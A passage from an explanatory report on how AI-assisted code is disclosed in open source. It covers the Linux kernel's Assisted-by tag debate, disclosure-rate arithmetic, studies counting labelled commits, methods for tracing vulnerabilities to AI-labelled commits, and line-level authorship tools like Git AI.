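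Shuah Khan, one of the maintainers, still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and Arnd Bergmann said he would find that handy for deciding whom to spend time helping. Such a tag would make some sense if nearly everyone uses AI, because it would mark the rarer case. But it would be just as hard to verify as Assisted-by, and people would have a stronger reason to add it falsely.

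The next day, Levin, who had proposed the original rule, posted the patch to remove it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the patch deletes the requirement from the documentation and the tag's handling from checkpatch.pl, a script that checks patches for common mistakes. Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal.

Maintainers still wanted to know how contributors had made their patches. Summit attendees suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter. If they do, reviewers get the information Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart had asked for in July, but, like Kubernetes' notes in pull requests, it stays out of the Git history.

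LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that losing that record will make it hard to tell, if the kernel gets worse, whether LLM-generated code introduced the defects. The loss is smaller than this suggests, since about nine in ten commits had no tag. Cover letters also stay in the public mailing list archive, and an investigator can reach them from a commit if the maintainer added the link. But Cook had rejected that route in 2025 as too laborious, and the lack of a fixed format makes it even harder to search.

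LPAR also worries about the kernel's open source licence, which relies on copyright. The US Copyright Office expects people registering a work to say which parts AI generated, and the blogger reasons that nobody will be able to do this for the kernel. The Assisted-by tag would not have solved that problem, because it never showed which lines of a commit came from a model.

### Pinchart's objection and Torvalds's answer

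Pinchart objected to the removal on the mailing list. According to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), he argued that the community should formally state what it expects and what is acceptable, even if it can't force everyone to comply and some developers will always cheat.

Torvalds replied sarcastically on 13 October. By that logic, he suggested, developers should prove they understand their programs by giving up compilers and writing in assembler, and they should write commit messages without a text editor. He refused to make "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'". He expects people to do their best and understand their code, and he sees little connection between that and their choice of tools.

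His reply is persuasive against a ban, but Pinchart was defending a statement of expectations, and the Assisted-by rule had never barred anyone from using a model. The comparison with compilers is also imperfect. A developer who suspects a compiler bug can rebuild the same source code with another version. With a model, the prompt is the nearest thing to source code, and the kernel's rule never required contributors to keep it. Cook had used the comparison for the opposite purpose in 2025, noting that developers do mention compiler versions in commit messages when a specific problem calls for it.

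Torvalds has the stronger case on responsibility. The person who signs off is responsible for the patch with or without the tag, and the October proposal would not change that. It would also leave in place a separate kernel document on generated content, which, as a developer noted in July, still includes a request that contributors disclose their use of code-generation tools.

### Whether the rule is gone

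Press reports differ on how final the decision was. Slashdot presented it as a ruling that people no longer had to declare their use of LLMs. Posch thought the change seemed certain to proceed, since key maintainers had already decided. Linuxiac cautioned on 16 October that support from several prominent maintainers did not mean the patch had been merged. New messages were still arriving in the thread that day.

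In early December 2026 it was unclear whether the kernel had since merged the patch. Either way, the summit's agreement makes a return to enforcement unlikely. On 8 November, announcing *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Torvalds (2026) wrote that AI had driven many of the fixes in it, and that he would stop repeating this because "we can just take it for granted".

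## How much AI-written code is labelled

In LWN's count for the Linux kernel, about 10% of commits carried an Assisted-by tag. Neither that figure nor counts of labels in other public repositories show how many commits involved AI, but simple arithmetic narrows down what the counts can mean.

### What a labelled share of 10% means

The disclosure rate is the share of AI-assisted commits that carry a label. If no label is false, then:

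labelled share = share of commits that used AI × disclosure rate

Suppose developers made 1,000 commits, used AI for 500 of them and labelled 100 of those 500. The disclosure rate is 20% of AI-assisted commits, and the labelled share is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% of all commits. If only the labelled share is known, dividing it by an estimate of AI use gives an estimate of the disclosure rate. AI use can't exceed 100%, so the disclosure rate must be at least 10%.

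With a labelled share of 10%, different levels of AI use give these results:

| Commits that used AI | Disclosure rate | Unlabelled commits that used AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |
| 75% | 13% | 72% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters to anyone who treats unlabelled commits as human work. In the example, 400 of the 900 unlabelled commits used AI.

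Some labels are false. According to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), anyone can write any co-author trailer, and a name that looks like a tool's may belong to a person. If 5 of the 100 labels in the example were false, the disclosure rate would be 19% instead of 20%. False labels distort the rate more in projects with few genuine ones.

The disclosure rate also depends on what counts as using AI. Counting only patches that a model wrote, as the kernel developer Boris Burkov did, gives a lower estimate of use and therefore a higher disclosure rate than also counting debugging with a model.

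### Counts across many repositories

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,226 GitHub repositories that were created before the end of March 2020, had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) and had received at least one pull request from a coding agent. Between June 2025 and August 2026, about 6% of some 2.8 million commits bore a recognised sign of one of five agents. If agents contributed to half of the commits, about 12% of the commits they contributed to were labelled.

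Claude Code accounted for 83% of the labelled commits. The researchers left out OpenAI's agent Codex because their rules could not identify its commits, and they describe their count of agent commits as a lower bound.

A count can also miss labels that exist. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 edition of World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories. Searching only for commits with Anthropic's bot address as the author would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Most of the others named Claude only in the commit message.

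Some labels never reach the commit history. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits, although AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests, contained 814,522 pull requests by Codex. Their explanation is that Codex's work usually arrives through squash merges, which remove the agent's name. A commit count may therefore miss AI use that a developer disclosed in the pull request.

Khosravani and Mockus also found that, in projects with at least one AI-attributed commit, the share of such commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. As in the kernel, the rise could reflect more AI use, more disclosure or both. Tool makers can also change the disclosure rate through default settings, without any decision by developers. Horikawa and colleagues note that Visual Studio Code changed its default for listing Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive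 releases.

### What developers write when they mention a tool

In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) studied the wording of 14,300 commits dated 2023 to 2025 from 7,393 GitHub repositories. Kraishan found the commits by searching commit messages for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "ai generated", then sorted them with 77 text patterns.

| What the message does | Example | Share of commits |
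|---|---|---|
| Mentions a tool without crediting it | "Adding Copilot support" | 64.8% |
| Credits AI with producing the code | "generated by Copilot" | 29.5% |
| Acknowledges help | "ChatGPT helped" | 1.0% |
| Matches no AI term | | 4.8% |

Kraishan found commits by searching for the names of AI tools. Such a search mostly returns commits that name AI tools, however common AI use is, so the 95.2% of messages that refer to AI doesn't show that use is widespread, as Kraishan concludes. The search also leaves out developers who used AI without mentioning it, and includes commits like "Adding Copilot support", which may contain no AI-written code. The 29.5% is therefore not a disclosure rate, and can't support Kraishan's conclusion that developers are strategic about admitting AI use.

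Among commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% credited it explicitly, compared with 12.2% for ChatGPT, 9.0% for Copilot and 8.6% for Cursor, an AI code editor. Kraishan suggests that disclosure culture differs between tools and that Anthropic's emphasis on transparency encourages Claude's users to disclose. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code, by default, adds a trailer crediting Claude to the commits it makes.

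The same default may explain much of the trend. Explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40% in November 2025. Over that period Claude's rate stayed between 60% and 77%, while Copilot's reached only 7.4%. A growing share of Claude commits in the sample would raise the overall rate even if no developer became more open about using AI.

Kraishan also tested whether labelled commits received more scrutiny. He could match only 3,239 commits to a pull request, and 311 of those explicitly credited AI. Pull requests for these 311 drew 3.68 comments on average, compared with 3.05 for commits that only mentioned a tool. Questions appeared in 38% of their comments, compared with 31%. Both effects are small, the number of formal reviews did not differ significantly, and the tone of the comments was close to neutral in both groups.

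This is weak evidence about the backlash that kernel developers said they feared. The comparison group includes people adding Copilot support to their software, not people who used AI without disclosing it. Developers who expected hostility could also have avoided it by leaving out the label.

It isn't clear which kinds of project the results apply to. Kraishan reports keeping only repositories with at least 100 stars, but in the paper's breakdown, 92.8% of the commits are in repositories with fewer.

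### Repositories where AI use is known

The disclosure rate is easy to calculate when AI wrote all of the code. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models generated all of the code for a computer-checkable version of a proof from quantum complexity theory. By June 2026 the repository had 2,778 commits, of which 464 came from accounts named after agents and another 324 had an agent as co-author. In total, 788 commits were labelled, a disclosure rate of 28.4%.

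The other 1,990 commits look like human work because, in the early days, agents running on people's computers committed under those people's names. The project wasn't hiding this, since its own paper reports the figures.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) covers 205 repositories in SWE-chat, a dataset of coding sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. Of these repositories, 117 (57.1%) had no AI-authored commits. The highest share of AI-authored commits in any repository was 55.6%.

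*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of repositories that each had at least one logged session with a coding agent, and compared the session logs with the code that developers committed. In a later release with 707 repositories, agents had written 55.3% of the committed lines on average. If agents' code entered one of these projects but its Git history shows no agent, labels are probably missing.

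Leith concludes instead that the dataset contains little AI-written history. The small number of logged sessions supports that explanation of the low percentages. The median repository had 8 sessions, and 17.6% of repositories had only one. If a repository has 2,000 commits and 8 sessions that each led to one commit, AI's share is 0.4% even with perfect labels. But the logs may also miss AI use, because they leave out work from before the developer installed the logging tool and work by colleagues who never installed it.

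The zeros are harder to explain this way. In a quarter of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, people wrote all the committed code, so a repository with one session could easily have no AI-written commits, but a repository with eight sessions is unlikely to have none.

Leith does not explain how the count identified AI-authored commits. If it used only the author field, it would have missed the trailers from Claude Code, which produced 85% of the sessions in SWE-chat's first release. Some of the zeros may therefore be commits that were labelled elsewhere. The figure is good evidence that the author field is unreliable, but it doesn't give a disclosure rate.

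Code that people copy from a chatbot is even less likely to carry a trailer, because no agent makes the commit. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) covers 23,065 student commits from three years of a prototyping course, none of which had an AI co-author trailer. Some students credited AI in ordinary sentences in their projects' README files.

### Labels in the code itself

Developers also leave notes such as "generated by ChatGPT" in code comments. Unlike a trailer, a comment survives a squash merge because it is part of the file, and it can mark a single function. A comment above the album function could still have been there nine months later, though anyone could have deleted it. It would not have shown which 8 lines the developer rewrote.

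In March 2026, Mao, Zhao and colleagues used such comments to collect AI-written code from GitHub for *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched code up to the end of 2025 for phrases that paired one of six words, including "by" and "using", with the name of one of 11 AI tools and models, and found 44,616 files. They filtered these with rules, a language model and some manual checking, which left 19,816 files from 12,749 commits. They then worked out which function or file each comment described.

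In hand-checked samples of 100 files, AI was involved in 88 of those the rules had accepted and 85 of those the language model had accepted. Roughly one accepted file in eight may therefore be a false positive.

Mao and colleagues compared AI-written code with human code and did not estimate how much code AI writes. Their work does show that results depend on where researchers look. ChatGPT dominated the comments, while Claude Code dominated the commit labels that Horikawa and colleagues counted. The two methods probably capture different habits, pasting code from a chatbot and letting an agent make the commit.

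### Why developers label AI-written code

Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, surveyed 111 developers about comments that label code as AI-generated. Of these developers, 76.6% said they always or sometimes declared AI-generated code, and 23.4% said they never did.

The 76.6% is a share of people, so the share of AI-written code that is labelled could be much lower. Most respondents chose "sometimes", which could describe someone who labels one commit in fifty.

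Developers who declared AI-written code did so to find it later for review and debugging, or because they thought openness was ethically right. Those who did not declare it often said they had changed the code extensively. Others thought a declaration was unnecessary and compared AI to online documentation or a developer forum.

Sometimes the project decides whether AI use is labelled. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) is a census of AGENTS.md files and Claude Code's equivalent, CLAUDE.md. Among the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting AI and 3.5% required it. For pull requests, about 6% required disclosure and 1.9% prohibited it. As in Kubernetes, some maintainers seem to want reviewers to know about AI use without keeping a permanent record of it.

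### Who ends up in the labelled sample

Compared with AI-assisted commits as a whole, labelled commits over-represent tools that add labels by default (such as Claude Code), projects that ask for disclosure, and a few people who are very open about using AI.

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that 0.43% of the year's pull requests disclosed AI use in the median quantum computing project, compared with 4.56% in the median mainstream scientific project. All eight mainstream projects asked contributors for disclosure, but only three of the eleven quantum projects did, so the gap may be a poor measure of differences in AI use. In one project, half of the 2026 commits were labelled, but one maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 labelled commits. About 3% of everyone else's commits were labelled.

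Incomplete labelling can distort a comparison between AI-assisted and other commits, and even reverse its result. Suppose 500 of 1,000 commits used AI, and 10% of those contain a flaw, compared with 5% of the rest. If developers labelled 100 of the AI-assisted commits at random, about 10 of those would be flawed. Among the 900 unlabelled commits, about 65, or 7.2%, would be flawed, because 400 of them also used AI. The measured difference would be 2.8 percentage points instead of 5.

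Now suppose that careful developers are more likely to use labels, and only 3 of the 100 labelled commits are flawed. The unlabelled group then includes the other 47 flawed AI-assisted commits and has a flaw rate of 8%. Comparing the two groups would make AI-assisted code look much safer than human code, even though it has twice as many flaws.

The bias can also go the other way. If developers stop labelling code once they have edited it heavily, as some in the survey by Kashif and colleagues did, the labelled sample will contain a larger share of code that people barely changed. A trailer added by default may also bring in careless users who never look at their settings. Researchers can't correct for these effects without knowing something about the unlabelled commits.

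Mao and colleagues found that AI-generated files had a higher proportion of comments than human-written ones. But they could only identify an AI-generated file if it contained a comment about AI, so their search method may explain at least part of the difference.

One study took its human code from before each repository's first known AI-assisted commit. This reduces the risk of unlabelled AI-written code in the human group, but it compares newer code with older code. Horikawa and colleagues found that commits without AI labels had also changed since 2020–21, with longer messages and more changed lines per file. They recommend comparing commits from the same period, which brings back the problem of unlabelled AI use.

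Studies of flaws in AI-written code have the same limits. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), for example, covers 6,699 repositories but includes AI-authored commits only where a tool left an explicit trace in Git.

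## Tracing vulnerabilities back to AI-written commits

Researchers can also start from known vulnerabilities and ask which came from AI-written code. For each vulnerability, they look for the commit that fixed it, trace the flaw back to the commit that introduced it, check that commit for signs of AI use, and judge whether the AI-written part caused the flaw. Every step misses some real cases, and some steps also include false ones.

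### From the fix to the bug-introducing commit

An advisory often links to the fix commit or its pull request. If it doesn't, searching commit messages for the CVE identifier may find the fix. *Agents on the Patch Path* reports that 4,431 of the 35,774 advisories GitHub had reviewed by September 2026 had no usable link even to a GitHub repository.

The usual way to trace a fix back to the commits that may have introduced the bug is the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. A Git diff shows a changed line as a deletion and an addition. SZZ takes each line that the fix deleted, runs git blame on the version just before the fix, and returns the commits that last changed those lines.

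SZZ works if the fix removes the lines that caused the bug. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, explain why it often fails. A developer may tidy up nearby code in the same commit, so some deleted lines have nothing to do with the bug. If a fix only adds lines, SZZ has nothing to trace. In one of their examples, a function fails to validate its inputs, and a developer fixes it by adding the validation. The album function has the same kind of flaw.

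### How often the tracing is wrong

Researchers score these tools by comparing the commits a tool returns with the commits that really introduced the bug:

precision = correct commits returned ÷ all commits returned

recall = correct commits returned ÷ all commits that introduced the bug

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If one commit introduced a bug and the tool returns that commit and one other, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 0.67.

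The Linux kernel is a good place to test this because its developers have named the bug-introducing commit in a "Fixes:" tag since 2013. On 200 kernel fixes, Risse and Böhme measured a precision of 0.49 for the original SZZ, meaning that about half the commits it identified had not introduced the bug. Its recall was 0.60 and its F1 was 0.54. Later variants that ignore formatting changes or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) had slightly lower F1 scores on the same fixes, at 0.52 and 0.50. The best earlier method, which uses a language model, reached 0.64.

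V-SZZ, a variant of SZZ for vulnerabilities, repeats the blame step until it reaches the earliest commit that touched a line, since vulnerabilities often date from a file's first version. *CommitShield* (2025) reports a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.79 for V-SZZ. It also notes that a vulnerability may have several introducing commits. If the test data list only one, a tool that correctly finds another is marked wrong.

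Coding agents do much better. Risse and Böhme gave an agent the fix and the history of every file it touched. The agent picked short pieces of text from the fix, searched the older commits for them and read the matches. It reached an F1 of 0.81 on the kernel data. An earlier version of their agent scored between 0.60 and 0.75 on three sets of fixes from other projects. Most of these fixes were for ordinary bugs, so the scores may not carry over to vulnerabilities.

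The agent also relies on the fix's commit message. On recent kernel fixes, that earlier version's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when Risse and Böhme withheld the message. A maintainer who describes a security fix vaguely to avoid alerting attackers would therefore make the flaw harder to trace. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) uses an agent for the same task and still treats automatic attribution as unreliable.

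### Tracing the album function

The photo company's flaw might never appear in a public database, because the service runs only on the company's own servers. But suppose the company also publishes its code and issues an advisory that links to the fix.

If the fix only adds an ownership check, SZZ returns no commit. If the developer instead rewrites the line that looks up the album so that it finds only the current user's albums, SZZ has a deleted line to trace, and git blame correctly leads to the squash-merged commit.

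But if a colleague had since renamed a variable in that line, SZZ would return the colleague's commit. The same error can attribute human mistakes to AI. If a person had written the function by hand and an agent had later renamed the variables, SZZ would return the agent's commit. This may happen fairly often, since Khosravani and Mockus found that agents that leave traces in commits, such as Claude Code, appear to do mostly maintenance.

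The next step is to check for signs of AI involvement. If the squash merge dropped the agent's trailer, the original commits may still be attached to the pull request on the hosting site. If the agent left no trailer there either, the flaw counts as having no known AI involvement.

Signs of AI use can also be misleading. *Agents on the Patch Path* first linked 498 advisories to such signs, then dropped 29 because a person's name had matched a tool's. For another 21, the only sign was an agent's instruction or configuration file in the repository, which shows that somebody had set up an agent there but not that it wrote a particular commit. The study examined the commits that advisories cite, usually the fixes, rather than those that introduced the flaws. In 448 advisories, a cited commit directly credited an AI tool. A search that only looks for an AI tool's name near a vulnerability would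 count these fixes as bugs introduced by AI.

### The Vibe Security Radar

*Vibe Security Radar*, from Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab), applies the whole method to public vulnerability databases. The name refers to "vibe coding", which means describing what a program should do and accepting the generated code without looking at it closely.

According to the method page of Vibe Security Radar, the software processes each vulnerability in six stages:

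1. It loads advisories in bulk from OSV, an open source vulnerability database, and from GitHub's advisory database.
2. It collects links to fixes from the US National Vulnerability Database.
3. If it still has no fix, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the vulnerability.
4. It copies the repository and runs an SZZ-style git blame on the files that matter to the flaw, as chosen by a language model.
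5. It checks each suspected commit for signatures of 40 AI tools, such as co-author trailers, bot email addresses and telltale phrases. It ignores ordinary bots that update dependencies or run tests.
6. A language model works out from the fix what went wrong, then judges whether each AI-labelled commit introduced the flaw.

Georgia Tech SSLab's README for the code describes two further safeguards. The software uses GitHub's records to split a squash merge into its original commits, which can recover lost trailers. After a first screening with a precision of about 80%, an agent that can search the repository investigates the remaining cases. The README has no accuracy figure for the agent's verdicts.

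The agent has to answer "did AI-authored code help cause this vulnerability?", and a yes includes cases where a person's edit also contributed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* makes a stronger claim, describing the cases as "the direct result of AI-generated code".

The magazine reports 6 CVEs in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* adds about 18 cases from 2025, for a total of 74. Of these, 14 were critical and 25 high in severity. They included command injection, where an attacker gets a program to run their commands, and ways to bypass a login. *VibeGuard* (2026) dates the total of 74 to 20 March, so the March figure covers only part of the month.

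The latest figures on the Radar's site run to 24 March 2026. They show 78 AI-linked CVEs, 43 of them critical or high.

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Code Tools Linked to Increased Vulnerabilities in Software*. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, told Infosecurity Magazine that this is mostly because Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's suggestions as a developer types leave no trace. Claude Code's wide use also contributes. Zhao said it accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in the preceding month. The ranking of tools is therefore a poor guide to which one writes the safest code.

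### OpenClaw's missing labels

Zhao's main example of what the Radar misses is OpenClaw, an open source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. The project had more than 300 security advisories, and Zhao said it relied heavily on vibe coding. But its developers had stripped most of the traces of AI tools, and his team could confirm only about 20 cases.

Several confirmed cases resemble the album function. In one, OpenClaw was meant to accept messages only from approved users, but it identified them by display name, which anyone can change, instead of by fixed account ID. In another, leaving the list of approved users empty let everybody in. Code like this passes an ordinary test because the approved users get through.

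From projects like this, Zhao estimated that the true number of cases in open source software was 5 to 10 times the Radar's count, or roughly 400 to 700. OpenClaw alone would suggest a larger factor, because if AI contributed to all 300 of its flaws, the Radar found one in fifteen. But few projects are likely to depend on AI as much as OpenClaw does, and some of its flaws may not come from a model. Zhao's range is a reasonable guess, but no measurement supports generalizing from OpenClaw to other projects.

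The lab plans to recognise AI-written code by its style instead of its labels. That would bring in projects like OpenClaw but also introduce detection errors.

### The advisories without a fix

ThreatCluster reports that the 74 cases came from 43,849 advisories, or 0.17%. Comparing that share with Claude Code's 4% of commits doesn't prove that AI-written code is unusually safe, because the method could never have linked many of those advisories to AI.

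Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories in the latest figures, about 11,200, had a fix that the software could use. The 78 AI-linked cases are 0.7% of those. If the other advisories had the same share of AI-linked flaws, the total would be about 325, four times the Radar's count, without allowing for missing labels. Their actual share is unknown, and many concern closed-source products whose code and history outsiders can't see.

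The 11,200 are still too many for a fair comparison. A vulnerability published in March 2026 may have been in the code since before coding agents existed, in which case the commit that introduced it could not have an agent's trailer. A fair rate would count only flaws introduced while developers were using agents.

Zhao rejected the ratio in an email to The Register. According to its article *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he called the 74 cases a lower bound and said the rest were not necessarily human-written, only that his team could not detect AI in them.

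### Scanning code that developers labelled

Counting CVEs misses flaws that nobody has found. Other researchers therefore take code labelled as AI-written and check it for flaws with static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments such as "by ChatGPT" and treated the code from that comment onwards as AI-written. They checked it with CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* used commit labels instead. It compared tool results for the code just before and just after each AI-labelled commit and counted an issue as introduced only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *LLMVul*, extracted C and C++ functions from labelled commits and called a function vulnerable if at least two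 of three tools flagged it.

| Study | Labelled code | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files, over 90% credited to ChatGPT | 12.1% of files |
| *Debt Behind the AI Boom* | 302,579 commits, mostly from Claude and Copilot | 1.7% of commits, for security issues |
| Farhad and Dass | 21,430 functions, two thirds from Claude Code | 7.2% of functions |

The shares can't be ranked because they measure different things. A file is usually longer than a function, so it has more code that could contain a flaw. The studies also cover different languages and tools, and 29% of the functions in *LLMVul* come from one repository.

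None of the three has a human comparison group. Without human-written code from the same projects and period, 7.2% could be better or worse than the rate for code people write. Farhad and Dass fairly describe their dataset as a basis for such research.

In the C and C++ functions, the most common mistakes were writes past the end of a memory buffer, a classic problem in those languages. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, the most common security issue was a file path built from unchecked input, which could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Schreiber and Tippe found flaws in 16% to 19% of Python files, depending on the AI tool, but in at most 9% of JavaScript files. In their data, the flaw rate seems to depend more on the language than on the tool.

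*Debt Behind the AI Boom* also tracks the issues over time. It found 484,366, of which 89% were code smells, weaknesses that make code harder to maintain. AI-labelled commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. Of all the issues, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 22.8% among issues more than nine months old, so an issue that survives the first months may stay for a long time. The study leaves out commits by people, so it can't show whether they also add more security issues than they remove.

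### What counts as a flaw

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du et al., 2026) ranks evidence of a vulnerability by how much it demonstrates. A label on a function is only a claim. A security patch is better evidence, because it shows that a developer changed the code to address a problem. A working exploit proves that an attacker can reach the flaw, at least in the test environment. The paper cites a finding that 78.9% of CVEs have no public exploit.

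A warning from a static analysis tool is weak evidence of a vulnerability. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, two of the researchers checked a sample of issues by hand and found that about 86% were real. Not all of these were exploitable, because the study also counts risky patterns that could become dangerous after later changes. In one example, Copilot wrote code that ran a system command through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The command was fixed text, so an attacker couldn't exploit it unless someone changed the code to include user input.

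Static analysis tools also miss flaws. Farhad and Dass cite research in which six tools together found only 7.6% of the vulnerabilities that formal methods had proved to exist in AI-generated code. Such tools would probably miss the flaw in the album function too, because the function contains no dangerous call to match and a general tool has no rule about album ownership.

The scanning studies identify AI involvement in a commit fairly reliably. In the same hand check, 99 of 100 attributions were correct, and the last could not be verified because the repository was gone. It is less certain that the flaws these studies find matter. The Radar starts from flaws that somebody reported and fixed, but it is less certain which commits introduced them.

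### Comparisons with human code

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and human code using a detector that estimates from the code itself whether AI wrote it, rather than relying on labels. The study applies the detector to commits from 2022 to 2025 in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

Fewer than a quarter of the vulnerabilities were attributed to AI. Median severity was nearly the same, at 7.0 out of 10 for AI flaws and 7.1 for human ones. Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. AI's share was highest for mistakes in escaping output and in cryptography. Wang and colleagues also found near-identical insecure code in unrelated projects.

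The detector is too inaccurate to support most of these findings. On a test set that was half AI-written and half human, it was right 71.8% of the time, and its published scores imply that it labelled about 29% of the human code as AI. If that rate held in real projects, it would report about 29% AI code in a project that contained none. Wang and colleagues found AI code in 25% to 45% of files, depending on the language, and in less than 25% of vulnerabilities. False alarms could account for much of both results. They also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although GitHub only opened Copilot to everyone in June of that year.

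Mislabelling would also explain the similar severity scores, because the two groups should look alike if much of the "AI" group is really human code. The difference in network exposure may come from the kind of code the detector labels as AI, such as repetitive web code.

The paper also gives contradictory results on whether AI does more harm than good. In its comparison by programming language, AI introduces a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language, but in its timeline, AI fixes more than it introduces for most of the period. *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, which has far more reliable labels, supports the first result.

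Mao and colleagues identified AI code from developers' comments and matched it with similar human-written code. The security differences depended on the programming language. Commits with AI involvement were smaller and more localised but needed more follow-up changes. This is better evidence than the detector-based comparison, though it covers only AI code that someone chose to label.

Experiments avoid the labelling problem because the researchers know who used AI. Schreiber and Tippe describe two with opposite results. Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote more vulnerabilities and were more confident in their code, while Sandoval and colleagues found that participants with AI did better on security. Both experiments used assistants much older than today's agents.

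*VibeGuard* cites a measurement by CodeRabbit that found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code. The figure covers all issues, not just security, and CodeRabbit sells automatic code review, so it benefits if people believe that AI-written code needs checking.

### Why the count rises

The Radar found more AI-linked CVEs in March 2026 than in all of 2025. Such a count can rise without the AI getting any worse. If a company makes 100 commits with AI in one year and 1,000 the next, and 1% of them contain a vulnerability in both years, its AI-linked vulnerabilities rise from 1 to 10. If its human commits have the same 1% rate, AI has not made its software less safe per commit.

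The number of commits that can be traced to AI grew quickly. Khosravani and Mockus attributed about 75,000 commits to coding agents in December 2024 and about 320,000 a month by mid-2025, shortly after the Radar's coverage begins. According to Zhao, Claude Code's share of public commits was still rising in early 2026. This growth probably explains part of the increase in AI-linked CVEs, but how much is unclear because months can pass between a flaw's introduction and its disclosure.

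The number of published vulnerabilities rose too. *Agents on the Patch Path* counts between 3,376 and 3,693 GitHub-reviewed advisories for each year from 2023 to 2025, and 10,492 for 2026 up to 23 September. OpenClaw had the most in 2026, but its 629 advisories are only 6% of that year's total. When three times as many flaws are reported, the number linked to AI will rise even if AI's share stays the same.

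A useful comparison of AI and human code would count flaws per commit or per line, in code of the same age, from the same projects, that people had checked for bugs equally closely. The Radar wasn't built for that, and its cases are more useful as examples of mistakes that defenders can look for in other repositories. Zhao points out that millions of developers use the same models, so an attacker who finds one recurring mistake can also search thousands of repositories for it.

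### An AI-linked CVE and the question of fault

An entry in the Radar shows that a commit with an AI label probably helped cause a flaw, but not what the developer asked for. The photo company's commit would be the same whether the developer had told the agent to check ownership and the agent left the check out, or nobody had mentioned ownership, though the mistake looks different in each case.

The entry also doesn't show what happened after the agent wrote the code. The developer edited it before submitting it, and a colleague approved it. Either could have noticed that anyone could delete any album. In Georgia Tech's article, Zhao advises developers to review AI output as they would "a junior developer's pull request", especially where it handles input and logins. That advice makes the people who release the code responsible for catching the flaw, whichever tool the entry names.

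## Line-by-line records of AI authorship and the edits that break them

Trailers contain no line numbers, so they can label only a whole commit. If the album function's commit had an Assisted-by trailer, an investigator still couldn't tell the agent's lines from the 8 that the developer rewrote or any that the formatter changed.

Developers could commit the agent's work separately from their own, but a squash merge would combine the commits. Some newer tools, such as Git AI, therefore record who wrote each line as each edit happens. Agent Trace is a proposed common format for these records.

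### How Git AI records a line

Git AI is an open source extension to Git whose creator wanted to know how much of their own code AI had written. The dashboards in Cursor and Claude Code counted every line the agent inserted, and according to Git AI's announcement of version 1.0, their totals never came close to the number of lines GitHub counted for the same period.

Git AI does not try to recognise AI code by its style, which Git AI's documentation calls an "anti-pattern". Instead, agents report their own edits through hooks, commands that run automatically at set points:

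1. Just before an agent edits a file, Git AI saves a checkpoint, a small local record of what has changed. It credits any changes since the previous checkpoint to the person.
2. The agent makes its edit.
3. Git AI saves another checkpoint and credits the new changes to the agent. It does the same after the agent runs a shell command, because a command can also change files.
4. When someone commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of line ranges and attaches it to the commit as a Git note, which leaves the commit message alone.

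Suppose the album function fills lines 101 to 140 of `albums.py`, and the developer rewrote lines 113–116 and 131–134. Leaving the renamed variables aside for now, the note would begin like this:

```
albums.py
  session_1 101-112,117-130,135-140
```

These ranges add up to 32 lines. `session_1` identifies one conversation with an agent. Further down, the note lists the agent and model, the person who ran the session, and a link to the transcript. The transcript stays outside Git, on the developer's computer or in a company's own store, partly so that secrets in it don't spread with the code.

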